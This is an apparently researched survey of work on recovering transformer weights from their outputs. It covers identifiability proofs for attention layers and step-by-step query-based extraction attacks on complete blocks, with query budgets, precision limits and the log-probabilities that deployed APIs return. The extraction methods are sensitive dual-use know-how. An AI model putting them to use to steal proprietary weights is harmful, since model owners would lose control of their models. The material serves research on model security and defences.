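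Bhattamishra and colleagues also gave a condition under which the weights are identifiable up to the order of the heads. It requires the weights of different heads to lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces, which is as special a case as equal scores. For almost all weight settings, their results left identifiability undecided. They asked whether any procedure could decide if two sets of multi-head weights compute the same function.

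### A canonical set of heads

Kim and Kim (2026) settled both questions for this model in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*. They define a canonical representation by merging all heads with the same score matrix, adding their value vectors, and discarding a merged head if the sum is zero. For example, suppose three heads have score matrices A, A and B and value vectors (1, 2), (3, −1) and (0, 1). Their canonical representation has two heads, one with A and (4, 1) and the other with B and (0, 1).

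Kim and Kim prove that two layers give the same outputs on all inputs of three tokens if and only if they have the same canonical representation, so checking whether two layers are equivalent only requires comparing two lists. The proof extends the attention weights to complex numbers, where heads with different scores have poles in different places, much as neurons do in Fefferman's theorem on tanh networks. If all the score matrices differ and no value vector is zero, no heads need to be merged or discarded. Generic multi-head weights are therefore identifiable up to the order of the heads and the freedom within the two products.

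Inputs of two tokens would not always be enough to determine the score matrices. Suppose two heads have the same value vector v but opposite score matrices, S and −S. On the tokens q + u and q, the heads put weights σ(s) and σ(−s) on the first token, where s = uᵀSq. These weights sum to 1, so the layer returns 2q·v + u·v, whatever S is. Adding a second copy of q to the input removes the ambiguity. The weights become eˢ/(eˢ + 2) and e⁻ˢ/(e⁻ˢ + 2), which sum to 0.667 when s = 0 but to 0.7 when s = ln 2.

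Kim and Kim's recovery algorithm also relies on repeated tokens. The outsider sends q + u followed by m copies of q, and subtracts the response to q alone. A head contributes cg/(m + g) to the difference, where g = eˢ and c = u·v. Suppose there are two heads, and the differences for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 7/4, 19/15, 1 and 29/35. A sum of two such fractions can be written as one fraction with four unknown coefficients, and these four values determine it:

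(5m + 9)/(m² + 4m + 3) = 2/(m + 1) + 3/(m + 3).

The denominators give g = 1 for one head and g = 3 for the other, so the heads' scores are 0 and ln 3. Dividing each numerator by its g gives c = 2 and c = 1. In general, 2H values of m are enough to separate H heads.

This yields the scores as an unordered list for each choice of u and q, so the outsider still has to work out which scores belong to the same head. Suppose the scores are 0 and 1.1 for the direction u₁, and 2 and 5 for u₂. Each head's score for u₁ + u₂ is the sum of its scores for u₁ and u₂, so the outsider queries that direction. If the results are 3.1 and 5, one head has the scores 1.1 and 2, and the other has 0 and 5. After matching the heads across enough directions, the outsider can find all the score matrices and value vectors by solving linear equations.

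With exact outputs and arithmetic, the algorithm succeeds with probability one over its random choice of directions. If the outsider knows the number of canonical heads, it takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about four per unknown. An upper bound on that number also works but requires more queries. For eight heads of token width 128, Kim and Kim recovered all 132,096 unknowns in each of 100 randomly generated layers, using 524,273 queries per layer. A real attention layer returns a vector rather than a single number, but each coordinate is a model of this kind, and all coordinates share the same score matrices.

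### How many digits the recovery needs

Those experiments used outputs with 180 digits, and the total error stayed below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in every run. Kim and Kim then rounded the outputs to double precision, about 16 digits, but kept the outsider's calculations precise. They counted a run as successful if the error was below 0.01.

| Heads | Token width | Unknowns | Queries | Successes, 180 digits | Successes, double precision |
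|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 24 | 69 | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| 4 | 3 | 48 | 137 | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| 8 | 3 | 96 | 273 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 4 | 8 | 288 | 1,017 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The errors in the weights grew in proportion to the errors in the outputs, but the constant of proportionality varied by more than eight orders of magnitude between runs. Kim and Kim also construct pairs of heads showing that this constant has no upper limit, even if the score matrices differ and the value vectors are not zero. An obvious cause of a large constant is two heads with nearly equal score matrices, because moving some of the value vector from one head to the other hardly changes the outputs. The exact non-identifiability of Proposition 7.1 therefore becomes a precision problem near the special settings.

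The failures in the table come from one algorithm, and better-chosen queries might need fewer digits. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, also August 2026) defines its own canonical representative and gives another polynomial-time algorithm for recovering it. In a finite-precision test, the algorithm recovered a six-head layer with token width 8 to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Errors in the outputs usually grow when the weights are computed from them, so an accuracy this close to the limit of double precision suggests that the outputs carried more digits than double precision allows. If so, the result does not contradict Kim and Kim's failures at similar sizes.

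Multi-head attention is the clearest case so far in which the outputs don't always determine the weights, but an outsider can still recover the weights up to differences that don't affect the outputs. When heads have equal scores, no one can tell from the outputs how the value vector was divided among them. An outsider can still recover a single merged head that computes the same function with fewer weights.

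Both the single-head and multi-head algorithms need chosen-vector access, which a public interface does not provide, and assume that attention ignores position. If the layer encodes position by rotation, copies of q at different distances from the last token get different scores, so the formula for repeated tokens no longer holds.

### Stacks without softmax

A stack of attention layers has a further symmetry between neighbouring layers. Suppose each layer has one head and no residual connection, and let Vᵢ be the combined value and output matrix of layer i. The second layer then receives only averages of vectors multiplied by V₁. For any invertible matrix C, replacing V₁ with CV₁, V₂ with V₂C⁻¹ and the second score matrix S₂ with (C⁻¹)ᵀS₂C⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. The linear network W₂W₁x has the same freedom, except that here S₂ must change too.

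Henry and colleagues analysed such stacks with softmax removed, so that each layer multiplies the values by the raw scores. The whole network is then a polynomial, which allowed them to use algebraic geometry. They proved that generic weights have exactly three kinds of symmetry:

- an invertible change of basis between the keys and queries of each layer;
- an invertible change of basis between each layer and the next;
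- a rescaling of each layer that the other layers cancel.

The third symmetry exists because each layer's output is proportional to its score matrix and to the cube of its input. Doubling S₁ doubles the first layer's output and multiplies the second layer's output by eight, so dividing V₂ by eight restores the original function.

A network with l layers in which all widths, including that of the keys, equal d has 3ld² weights. The changes of basis within layers remove ld² dimensions, the changes of basis between layers remove (l − 1)d², and the rescalings remove l. That leaves (l + 1)d² − l dimensions, about a third of the original number if the network is deep.

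The remaining quantities are each layer's effective score matrix, which is its score matrix expressed in the coordinates of the original input, and the product of all the value matrices. For the second layer, the effective score matrix is V₁ᵀS₂V₁. Without softmax, the outputs determine the effective score matrices and the value product up to rescaling. The theorem requires at least three tokens and excludes some special weights, such as those that give an effective score matrix of rank one.

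Henry and colleagues conjectured that restoring softmax would remove the rescalings and leave the rest of the result unchanged. To test this, they built two-layer softmax networks with widths from 3 to 10 and counted the independent directions in which small weight changes affected the outputs. The counts matched the conjecture at every width. This kind of count can rule out a continuous family of equivalent weights, but it could miss a second, isolated solution far from the first.

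*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, January 2026) still described the identifiability of deep non-linear attention as an open problem. Marchetti and Kohn worked on both papers.

### Stacks with softmax

In October, Konda (2026) proved the conjecture for softmax and a broad class of similar functions in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*. The theorem covers stacks of any depth with one head per layer and no mask, so every position attends to every other. It requires that the product of the value matrices is not zero and that no effective score matrix before the last layer is skew-symmetric, meaning equal to minus its own transpose. The network's function then determines the product of the value matrices and every effective score matrix exactly. The conditions exclude only a measure-zero set of weights.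 The proof also shows that weights violating the conditions cannot produce the same function as weights that meet them.

The proof starts with inputs in which every token is the same vector m. Any weighted average of these tokens is also m, so each layer only multiplies the vector by its value matrix, and the output reveals the product of all the value matrices. To find the score matrices, Konda moves two tokens slightly apart, to m + εz and m − εz. In the coordinates of the original input, a layer with score matrix S shifts their mean by about ε²(mᵀSz)z and shrinks their offsets from the mean from ±εz to about ±ε³(zᵀSz)z. The second layer therefore receives tokens that are only about ε³ apart and shifts the mean by about ε⁶. In exact arithmetic, the outsider can find the first score matrix from the ε² term, subtract the first layer's contribution, find the second matrix from the ε⁶ term,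 and continue in this way.

The table below shows how quickly these effects shrink when ε = 0.1 and all the coefficients are about 1. The last column shows how the outputs' sensitivity to one layer's key and query weights falls when we multiply the key and query weights in every layer by a small factor t.

| Layer | Distance of tokens from mean on entry | Shift in the mean | Sensitivity proportional to |
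|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | t |
| 2 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | t⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | t¹⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁵⁴ | t⁵³ |

Double precision cannot register a change of 10⁻¹⁸ in a number close to 1, so this experiment could not detect the third layer's weights even though the function determines them. Konda proved the exponents in the last column and confirmed them numerically. For a four-layer network with t = 0.02, the weakest sensitivity was about 4 × 10⁻⁹². When Konda increased the output noise from 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.57 × 10⁻⁷ in a test with one unknown second-layer weight, the typical error in the recovered weight rose from 0.5 per cent to 131 per cent.

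This weakness can look like non-identifiability. In a three-layer network with 96 weights, the symmetries account for 44 dimensions and the other 52 affect the outputs. At small t, a standard calculation in double precision found only 40 of the 52, because the 12 in the third layer fell below its threshold. An outsider relying on it would wrongly conclude that those 12 were free.

The loss of sensitivity depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Konda shows that, with identity value matrices, multiplying the score matrices by t² has the same effect as multiplying the inputs by t and the outputs by 1/t. An outsider who is allowed to scale the inputs by 1/t can therefore undo the loss. In a transformer, normalization fixes the length of the vectors that enter attention, so scaling the inputs would not help. But the scores in trained models need not be small, and Konda leaves open how common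 weak sensitivity is in practice.

### When one layer hides the layers above it

Konda also studied the exceptional weights. If a layer's score matrix is zero, softmax gives every token the same weight, and all positions receive the same average. Every later layer then averages identical vectors, so its score matrix has no effect and could be anything. The outputs still determine the zero matrix and the score matrices below it, provided the ones below are not skew-symmetric.

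As in the first fibre of Khilar's toy model, the layers below never produce the inputs that would reveal these weights. This kind of collapse happens only when the weights take exact, special values. A residual connection prevents it by adding each token's own vector to the common average, which keeps the tokens different.

The results classify every fibre for two-layer softmax stacks, including the exceptional ones, but some combinations of skew-symmetric and other special score matrices remain unclassified for deeper stacks with three or more tokens.

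### What remains unproved

No theorem yet covers a deep stack with several heads per layer. Kim and Kim's result applies to a single layer whose output the outsider sees directly. Konda's proof follows one average through each layer, and several heads with different scores would complicate this. Konda also lists causal masks and residual connections as open, and language models that generate text use both.

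Residual connections should remove the freedom between neighbouring layers. With them, a change of basis has to run through the whole model, like the rotation in Carlini and colleagues' lemma. Henry and colleagues expect residual connections to break the rescaling symmetry too. But Shahverdi and colleagues warn that residual connections reduce identifiability, because setting a layer's contribution to zero changes the network's effective depth. For example, if one of two neighbouring layers contributes nothing, swapping the two leaves the function unchanged. These views are compatible if the ambiguity arises only for special weights, but nobody has proved this.

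There is also no practical method for recovering a deep stack. Konda's proof subtracts the exact contribution of each recovered layer, and any error in that layer could exceed the much smaller contribution of the next one. Like Fefferman's proof, it needs a continuous range of inputs, so it does not show that token sequences would determine the weights.

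## Complete transformer blocks and small stacks of them

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues listed attention, normalization, residual connections, limited precision and token inputs among the obstacles to extracting language models. By August 2026, Wang and colleagues had extracted a single attention head followed by a ReLU layer, and Kim and Kim had extracted several heads followed by a ReLU layer, but neither model had normalization or residual connections. In December, Zheng and colleagues recovered complete blocks, even when they ran in 16-bit arithmetic. They assume the outsider can feed the block any real vectors up to a certain length, so token inputs remain an obstacle.

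### One block, one output vector

The outsider sends a sequence of vectors of width d, the last of which is x. At that last position, the attention sublayer produces z = x + a, where a is the attention output. The feedforward sublayer then produces z + G(norm(z)), where G is the feedforward function. The outsider sees only z + G(norm(z)), not z, the attention weights or the outputs at earlier positions.

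They know the architecture, including the numbers of heads and neurons. They also know the small constant ε in RMSNorm, which divides a vector by √(ε + the mean square of its entries). The block has no positional encoding.

Zheng and colleagues study two kinds of feedforward layer, ReLU with biases and SwiGLU without them. For a normalized input w, a SwiGLU neuron multiplies SiLU(g·w) by u·w, where g holds its gate weights and u its value weights. It then multiplies its vector of output weights, o, by this product and adds the result to the layer's output.

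A complete block is hard to extract because an outsider cannot observe either sublayer alone. The feedforward layer's input depends on the unknown attention weights, and the residual connection adds the layer's output to a vector the outsider cannot see.

### Which weights to look for

Zheng and colleagues first remove the quantities that no query could determine. As before, each attention head affects the output only through two products of its matrices. Queries can't determine the normalization gains either, because doubling one gain in the first normalization and halving the query, key and value weights for that coordinate leaves every output unchanged. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the first set of gains into each head's two products, and the second set into the feedforward weights. In a SwiGLU neuron, doubling u and halving o also changes no output, so only their product is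 identifiable.

These freedoms are small relative to the number of parameters. The largest SwiGLU block tested has width 256, eight heads of width 32 and 1,024 neurons, for a total of 1,049,088 parameters. The freedoms within the heads account for 16,384 dimensions, the gains for 512 and the neurons' scales for 1,024, which together equal 1.7 per cent of that total.

A ReLU block can have further free weights in neurons that never switch between on and off. A normalized vector has length at most √d, so a neuron whose switching hyperplane is more than √d from the origin is either on for every query or off for every query. Zheng and colleagues assume there are no such neurons.

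The rotation that hides the final-layer matrix in Carlini and colleagues' lemma does not apply here, because it turns every hidden state inside the model, and an outsider who supplies and reads those states directly would notice.

### The sum of the heads

Recovery starts with a matrix M, the sum of the heads' value–output products. When the sequence has only one vector x, every head gives it a weight of 1, so the attention output is norm(x)M.

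In a ReLU block, the outsider finds M by using sequences that end in a zero vector. A zero query has an inner product of zero with every key, so every head gives all positions equal weight. If some of the earlier vectors are copies of a vector p and the rest are zero, z is a multiple of norm(p)M, and adding copies makes z longer without changing its direction.

The residual connection carries this growth through to the output, while normalization almost removes it from the feedforward layer's input. With ε = 10⁻⁵, if the root mean square of z's entries grows from 0.1 to 0.5, the value after normalization grows only from 0.9995 to 0.99998. The feedforward contribution therefore stays nearly constant, and the slope of the output against the number of copies gives norm(p)M. A few rounds of least squares on the same answers correct for the small remaining change. The residual connection and normalization,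 which Carlini and colleagues listed as obstacles, thus help to separate the sublayers.

### The feedforward layer

Once the outsider knows M, they can calculate z for any one-vector query and subtract it from the output. This leaves G(norm(z)), so each query gives an input to the feedforward layer and the matching output.

Earlier attacks on ReLU networks searched for kinks by taking tiny steps. Rounding would hide such steps in 16-bit arithmetic, so Zheng and colleagues train a network on widely spaced inputs. They give it twice as many neurons as the target, because a network of the right size often ends training with a poor fit. They then merge neurons that switch on or off at nearly the same hyperplane and keep those that best explain the kinks in the data.

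Some of the remaining neurons may have the wrong sign. As in the earlier attacks, each wrong sign adds only an error that is linear in the input. The outsider fits the total error as a d × d matrix and works out which neurons would produce it. At width 256, this gives 65,536 equations for 1,024 yes-or-no unknowns, so an ordinary linear solve can find them without trying combinations of signs.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that existing attacks generally do not extend to networks whose layers widen, because the equations lack sufficient rank. A transformer's feedforward layer widens, from 256 to 1,024 in the largest test, but only a linear map follows the wide layer, and the outsider can fit that map by combining many inputs.

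The fit needs inputs of varied lengths, which the constant ε makes possible. If ε were zero, normalization would give every vector the same length. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a vector whose entries have a root mean square of 0.0018 comes out at half the maximum length. An outsider who can send or produce such small vectors can therefore test points inside the sphere as well as on its surface.

### Why negating the inputs helps

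Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, use pairs of opposite inputs to take a gated neuron apart. GLU, or gated linear unit, is the family to which SwiGLU belongs. The method depends on the identity

SiLU(s) = s/2 + (s/2)·tanh(s/2),

where the first term changes sign with s and the second does not.

A neuron with one input x, gate weight 2 and combined value and output weight 3 outputs 5.285 at x = 1 and 0.715 at x = −1. Half the sum of these outputs is 3.000, and half their difference is 2.285. If the gate weight were −2, the outputs would be −0.715 and −5.285, so half the sum would be −3.000, but half the difference would still be 2.285. The difference therefore gives the size of the weights whatever the gate's sign, and the sum then gives that sign.

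Zheng and colleagues first use this idea to find M in SwiGLU blocks. They send a single small vector x, then −x. Half the difference between the two outputs is x + norm(x)M plus a contribution from the feedforward layer. That contribution shrinks with the cube of the normalized input, so it is negligible for very small inputs.

Negating the inputs helps again with longer sequences, in both kinds of block. An attention score multiplies two inputs, so reversing the sign of every vector leaves the scores unchanged. The values and the last vector, which the residual connection adds, both change sign, so the hidden vector z becomes exactly −z. The outsider then has two outputs, with 2d numbers in all, from which to find the d entries of z.

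A simplified example with one dimension and no normalization shows why the second output matters. Suppose the outsider knows that the feedforward layer is G(z) = −3·ReLU(z − 1) and observes the output z + G(z) = −1. Both z = −1 and z = 2 produce this output. Negating z changes the output to 1 if z was −1, or to −2 if z was 2, so the second output identifies the original z.

Two outputs do not always determine z uniquely, so Zheng and colleagues start with a sequence of identical vectors, for which they can calculate z from M. They then move gradually towards the sequence they want, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Subtracting the last input from the final z gives the attention output, which the block never returns.

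### Separating the heads

The attention output still adds all the heads together. To separate them, the outsider places three pairs of vectors around a base vector q, each pair symmetric about q along the same fixed direction. If a head gives both sides the same scores, its average stays at q. Otherwise the average shifts along that direction, and the head's value–output product maps the shift to a fixed vector multiplied by the shift's size.

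Changing q rescales each head's shift but does not change the vector being scaled. By comparing how the output responds at several values of q, the outsider can find the heads' value vectors, which are the directions that only stretch or shrink, each by its own factor. The method fails when two heads scale by the same factor at every q. This happens when their score matrices are identical, in which case no method could distinguish the heads from the outputs.

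The outsider next uses two-vector sequences, choosing q so that only one head responds to the fixed direction. Subtracting two suitably chosen outputs cancels the other heads' contributions and gives most of that head's value–output matrix. Repeating this with three fixed directions fills in the rest. Once the outsider knows these matrices, each attention output gives one score per head. The outsider can rebuild a score matrix of rank 32 from measurements along 64 row directions and 64 column directions, without measuring all 65,536 entries.

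Every stage passes some error on to the next, so Zheng and colleagues finish by adjusting the recovered weights until the whole block reproduces its observed outputs. They adjust the attention matrices first and then all the weights together. The joint adjustment requires no new queries.

### Seventy-two blocks

All 72 test runs succeeded, across five widths from 16 to 256, both kinds of feedforward layer and four number formats. The table shows the results for the largest ReLU block (788,224 parameters). Parameter errors are for the worst head or neuron, after matching and rescaling.

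| Arithmetic | Largest error from one rounding | Output error | Worst head | Worst neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FP16 | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.14% | 1.2% |
| BF16 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.1% |

FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats, but BF16 has a wider range and less precision. Zheng and colleagues measured the output error on 256 random sequences of five vectors, comparing a copy that ran in 64-bit arithmetic with a target that rounded at every step. Over all 72 runs, the error was at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ when the target used 64-bit arithmetic and 0.8 per cent when it used BF16. Even a perfect copy would have disagreed somewhat with the target in the 16-bit tests because of the target's rounding.

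The parameter errors are strong evidence that the effective parameters of blocks like these are identifiable from their outputs, though they don't prove it for all blocks. In 64-bit arithmetic, every search started from random feedforward weights and ended within about 10⁻¹³ of the owner's effective parameters. If very different effective parameters could produce the same outputs, the searches should often have ended at those. Zheng and colleagues prove that individual stages work under stated conditions and with exact outputs, but their complete numerical procedure has no such guarantee.

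At the largest size, the attack took between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter. Each answer contains 256 numbers, so the outsider collected between about 65 and 120 numbers per parameter. The second column below breaks down the queries for the SwiGLU block. The third applies the same formulas to a block the size of those in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with width 4,096, 32 heads and 11,008 neurons.

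| Stage | Queries at width 256 | Projected queries at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the heads | 32,776 | 524,296 |
| Feedforward layer | 36,864 | 396,288 |
| Separate heads | 185,648 | 9,651,344 |
| Refinement | 12,800 | 204,800 |
| Total | 268,088 | 10,776,728 |

The larger block has about 202 million parameters, so the projected number of queries is roughly 0.05 per parameter. Nobody has tested whether 36 queries per neuron would still be enough at that size, or whether the offline fitting would still find the right weights. If so, computing time would limit the extraction of larger blocks more than the number of queries would.

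### Gated layers with trained weights

Zheng and colleagues drew all their weights at random. Shi and Fu tested gated feedforward layers from published Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, so their results show whether training makes the weights harder to recover. In Shi and Fu's tests, the attacker sends vectors directly into one isolated layer and reads its raw output.

Asselineau and colleagues' attack on smooth activations does not cover gated layers. Shi and Fu estimate second derivatives and use them to find candidate directions for the gate weights. They then use opposite inputs to find the sizes and signs, as in the example above.

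With high-precision outputs, the method recovered six Qwen layers using all 1,024 input coordinates and 128 of the outputs. The median output error ranged from 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶. In a Llama layer restricted to 256 input coordinates, it found all 8,192 gate directions. The Gemma experiment used all 1,152 inputs and outputs. The method therefore worked on trained weights, at least in a layer that the outsider can reach directly.

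Shi and Fu also tried to recover the exact stored weights. The outputs do not determine how a neuron's scale divides between u and o, but the owner stores both lists in a known format, and most divisions would require numbers that the format cannot represent exactly. Shi and Fu therefore chose the division that rounding changes least, which puts into practice Carlini and colleagues' suggestion that knowledge of rounding could resolve an ambiguity. This method cannot resolve factors of two, because doubling a binary floating-point number changes only its exponent. In four tests where the target ran in 16-bit or 32-bit formats, the median output error was between 0.3 and 4.6 per cent, and Shi and Fu did not recover every stored weight in any of them.

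Shi and Fu's isolated layer is easier to attack than one inside a block because they can send it inputs whose entries have a standard deviation of 30, which lets them separate a gate's size from its other weights. Inside a block, normalization keeps the root mean square of the entries below 1 before the gains are applied, so Zheng and colleagues estimate the gate's size from differences among the inputs that normalization allows. They have not tried this on trained weights, so nobody has yet extracted a complete block with trained weights.

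### What rounding removes

Many attacks estimate a second derivative by querying at x − h, x and x + h and computing

(f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h))/h².

If the model rounds its outputs to multiples of Δ, each output can be off by Δ/2, and the estimate by 2Δ/h². A larger step h reduces this error but adds another of about h²/12, assuming a fourth derivative of about 1. The best h leaves a possible total error of about 0.8√Δ. For outputs just above 1, Δ is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.0078 in BF16, so the possible error rises from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.07.

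Later calculations can amplify these errors further. Zheng and colleagues cite Xu, Zhang and Wang's *Finite-Precision Error Analysis of Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) as documenting this problem in extraction attacks. Even slight rounding can stop a method that uses very small steps. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded a ReLU network's outputs to multiples of 2⁻³¹, which changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion but completely broke the 2020 attack.

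Yet Zheng and colleagues recovered blocks that rounded far more coarsely. They avoided small steps where possible and fitted many widely spaced outputs at once, so that rounding errors partly cancelled. In the largest SwiGLU block, they recovered M to within 0.13 per cent in BF16, although a single rounding can cause an error of 0.4 per cent.

The amount of output per query also matters. Kim and Kim's algorithm nearly always failed on four heads with double-precision outputs, whereas Zheng and colleagues recovered eight heads from 16-bit outputs. This is probably partly because Kim and Kim's outsider sees only one number per query, which mixes all the heads together. In a vector of 256 numbers, each head's contribution has its own direction, so the heads are much easier to tell apart.

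FP16's limited range creates a separate problem. To find M in a SwiGLU block, Zheng and colleagues normally send vectors with entries of around 10⁻¹⁵, which FP16 rounds to zero. They instead use larger vectors and dilute them by placing one, two or three copies in a sequence of 256 vectors, the rest of which are zero. Combining the three results cancels the largest errors from the feedforward layer. This takes 65,536 extra queries at width 256, but it works in FP16.

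Rounding still removes information about individual weights. In the smallest ReLU blocks, the worst neuron recovered from BF16 outputs was off by 8.9 per cent, but the output error in the test was at most 0.5 per cent.

### More than one block

An attacker who could feed vectors into each block and read its output could repeat the attack on every block separately. If they can feed vectors only into the bottom of a stack and read only the output at the top, they don't know the vectors that pass between blocks.

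In November 2026, Lin, Ma and colleagues presented an attack on such stacks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers*. According to Zheng and colleagues, the attack handles normalization, residual connections, SwiGLU layers and rotary positional encodings that the outsider knows. It separates the layers by scaling the inputs and aims for an equivalent model. The outsider sees the final hidden state at every position, whereas Zheng and colleagues allow access only at the last position. Lin, Ma and colleagues tested the attack on small synthetic models using 128-bit arithmetic, which carries about 34 digits.

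Scaling can help because normalization and residual connections treat length differently. Suppose the outsider multiplies an input x by a large number s, and let n be the normalized x. For two sublayers f₁ and f₂, the final hidden state is approximately

s·x + f₁(n) + f₂(n) + (1/s)·c,

where c is the effect of the first sublayer's output on the second. The residual connection carries a vector so long that the first sublayer hardly changes its direction, so both sublayers receive nearly the same input. By varying s, the outsider can separate the sum f₁(n) + f₂(n) from c, which depends on the order of the sublayers.

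This expansion also shows why a stack needs more precise outputs than a single block. Suppose the entries of x, f₁(n), f₂(n) and c are all about 1. With s = 1,000, c changes the output by about 0.001. In 64-bit arithmetic, numbers near 1,000 are about 10⁻¹³ apart, so the change is easy to detect. In BF16, numbers near 1,000 are 4 apart, so rounding hides even the sum of the two sublayers' outputs. With s = 10, the spacing falls to 0.06 and the change grows to 0.1, but the terms the expansion omits also grow. Better methods may need fewer digits, as they did for single blocks, but no one has yet recovered a stack from 16-bit outputs.

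### Random blocks and trained ones

Random weights make some of the known difficulties unlikely. In Zheng and colleagues' ReLU blocks, a typical neuron switches on or off at a hyperplane about 0.2 from the origin. At width 256 the normalized inputs fill a ball of radius 16, so almost every neuron is active on about half of them. Ito and colleagues found that trained networks can contain neurons that almost never switch, and a fit to ordinary queries could miss these. The attention scores in the random blocks are also moderate, typically around 1. A trained model may have heads with much larger scores, or two heads that are nearly alike, and either would make the weights harder to calculate from rounded outputs.

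The missing positional encoding matters less than it seems to. Models such as GPT-2 add position vectors before the first block, so the blocks themselves have no positional encoding to recover. Rotary encodings act inside each block, but they would not affect the recovery of M or of the feedforward layer, because a zero query still gives every position a score of zero and a lone vector still gets a weight of 1. The steps that separate the heads would need to change, because two identical vectors at different positions could have different scores. Many recent models also share keys and values between heads. Zheng and colleagues have not tested this, but such a layer is a special case of the attention they already recover.

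Attention, normalization and residual connections therefore do not generally make a block's effective parameters unidentifiable to an outsider who can feed that block chosen vectors and see its outputs. The outsider can still make a close copy from 16-bit outputs. Hasan and Vassilev point out that an outsider could get such access where a provider splits a model into modules that run separately. At the projected 10.8 million queries per block, the 32 blocks of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA would take about 345 million queries, provided that the outsider could reach each block on its own.

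## Deployed language models: text in, limited scores out

The attacks on complete blocks require an outsider to feed in vectors of real numbers, but a customer of a deployed language model sends text, images or files and gets back text, sometimes with scores for a few tokens. The limit on inputs can make weights unidentifiable, while the limit on outputs mostly makes them harder to find.

### Five kinds of access

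The table lists the kinds of access roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Access | What the outsider chooses | What the outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Visible activations | Tokens | The vectors that enter each weight matrix, and the final probabilities |
| Chosen vectors | Real-valued vectors | The output vector of a block or stack |
| Full logits | Tokens | A score for every token in the vocabulary |
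| A few log-probabilities | Tokens | Text, with scores for the likeliest candidates at each step |
| Sampled text | Tokens | Text |

Some schemes for privacy-preserving inference let the customer's computer compute the non-linear steps, which exposes the vectors between layers. Li, Wang and colleagues used such vectors to extract weights from GPT-2 and Pythia-70m for about $1 in queries, even though the scheme had shuffled each vector's entries (*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, 2026).

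The first two kinds are not strictly comparable, because one offers more outputs and the other more inputs. The last three can be ranked by how much they reveal. Anyone with the full logits can pick out the top 20 or sample a token, but nobody can recover the full logits from a single top-20 list or sampled token.

### What the interfaces return in late 2026

The interfaces that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic document return at most about 20 scores per token, and several return none.

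OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its Responses API, lists text, images and files as possible inputs. A customer can ask for log-probabilities along with the output text. These cover the 20 most likely tokens, according to *Class ResponseTextDoneEvent.Logprob*, a page on OpenAI's Java library.

Not every OpenAI model offers log-probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can request log-probabilities only if they turn off reasoning, the text that a model generates for itself before it answers. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, does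 not mention log-probabilities.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) describes scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives. The reference for LangChain, a third-party library, gives a range of 1 to 20 candidates. A developer moving to Google's newer Interactions API complained in a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that it had no setting for log-probabilities.

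Anthropic lets customers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's interface, but lists the log-probability field as always empty. Customers therefore get only sampled text, and the samples may not follow the model's probabilities exactly. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* mentions a text watermark, and watermarks often work by influencing which tokens the model picks. Some models' output may lack the watermark if the customer changes the temperature.

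Reasoning also changes what an outsider can learn from samples. Without reasoning, the next-token probabilities are softmax(W·g(p)), where p is the prompt. A reasoning model first generates hidden text r, so its first visible token depends on both p and r. If the outsider sends the same prompt many times, the visible token frequencies estimate an average of softmax outputs over the possible r. The logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms, so the estimated log-probabilities generally do not lie in the h-dimensional subspace from which W was recovered in 2024.

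### Enough equations

LLaMA-7B has about 7 billion weights. Even with full logits, one prompt yields at most 4,096 independent numbers, because the logits are computed from a final hidden state with 4,096 entries. An outsider therefore needs at least about 1.7 million prompts (7 billion ÷ 4,096) to collect as many numbers as there are weights.

There are far more possible prompts than that. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion two-token prompts and 33 trillion three-token prompts. The two-token prompts alone would supply about 600 numbers per weight, so we cannot conclude that the weights are unidentifiable on the grounds that there are too few equations.

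Here the outsider solves for one fixed set of weights and embeddings instead of a new hidden state for every prompt, so the shortfall that blocked a second round of the 2024 method does not arise.

Having more equations than weights does not prove that the weights are identifiable. In Khilar's toy model, a few hundred queries give more equations than the model has weights, yet 1,792 weights remain free after any number of queries. Identifiability depends on how many of the equations are independent, which can't be determined from the number of queries alone.

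### The cost of short answers

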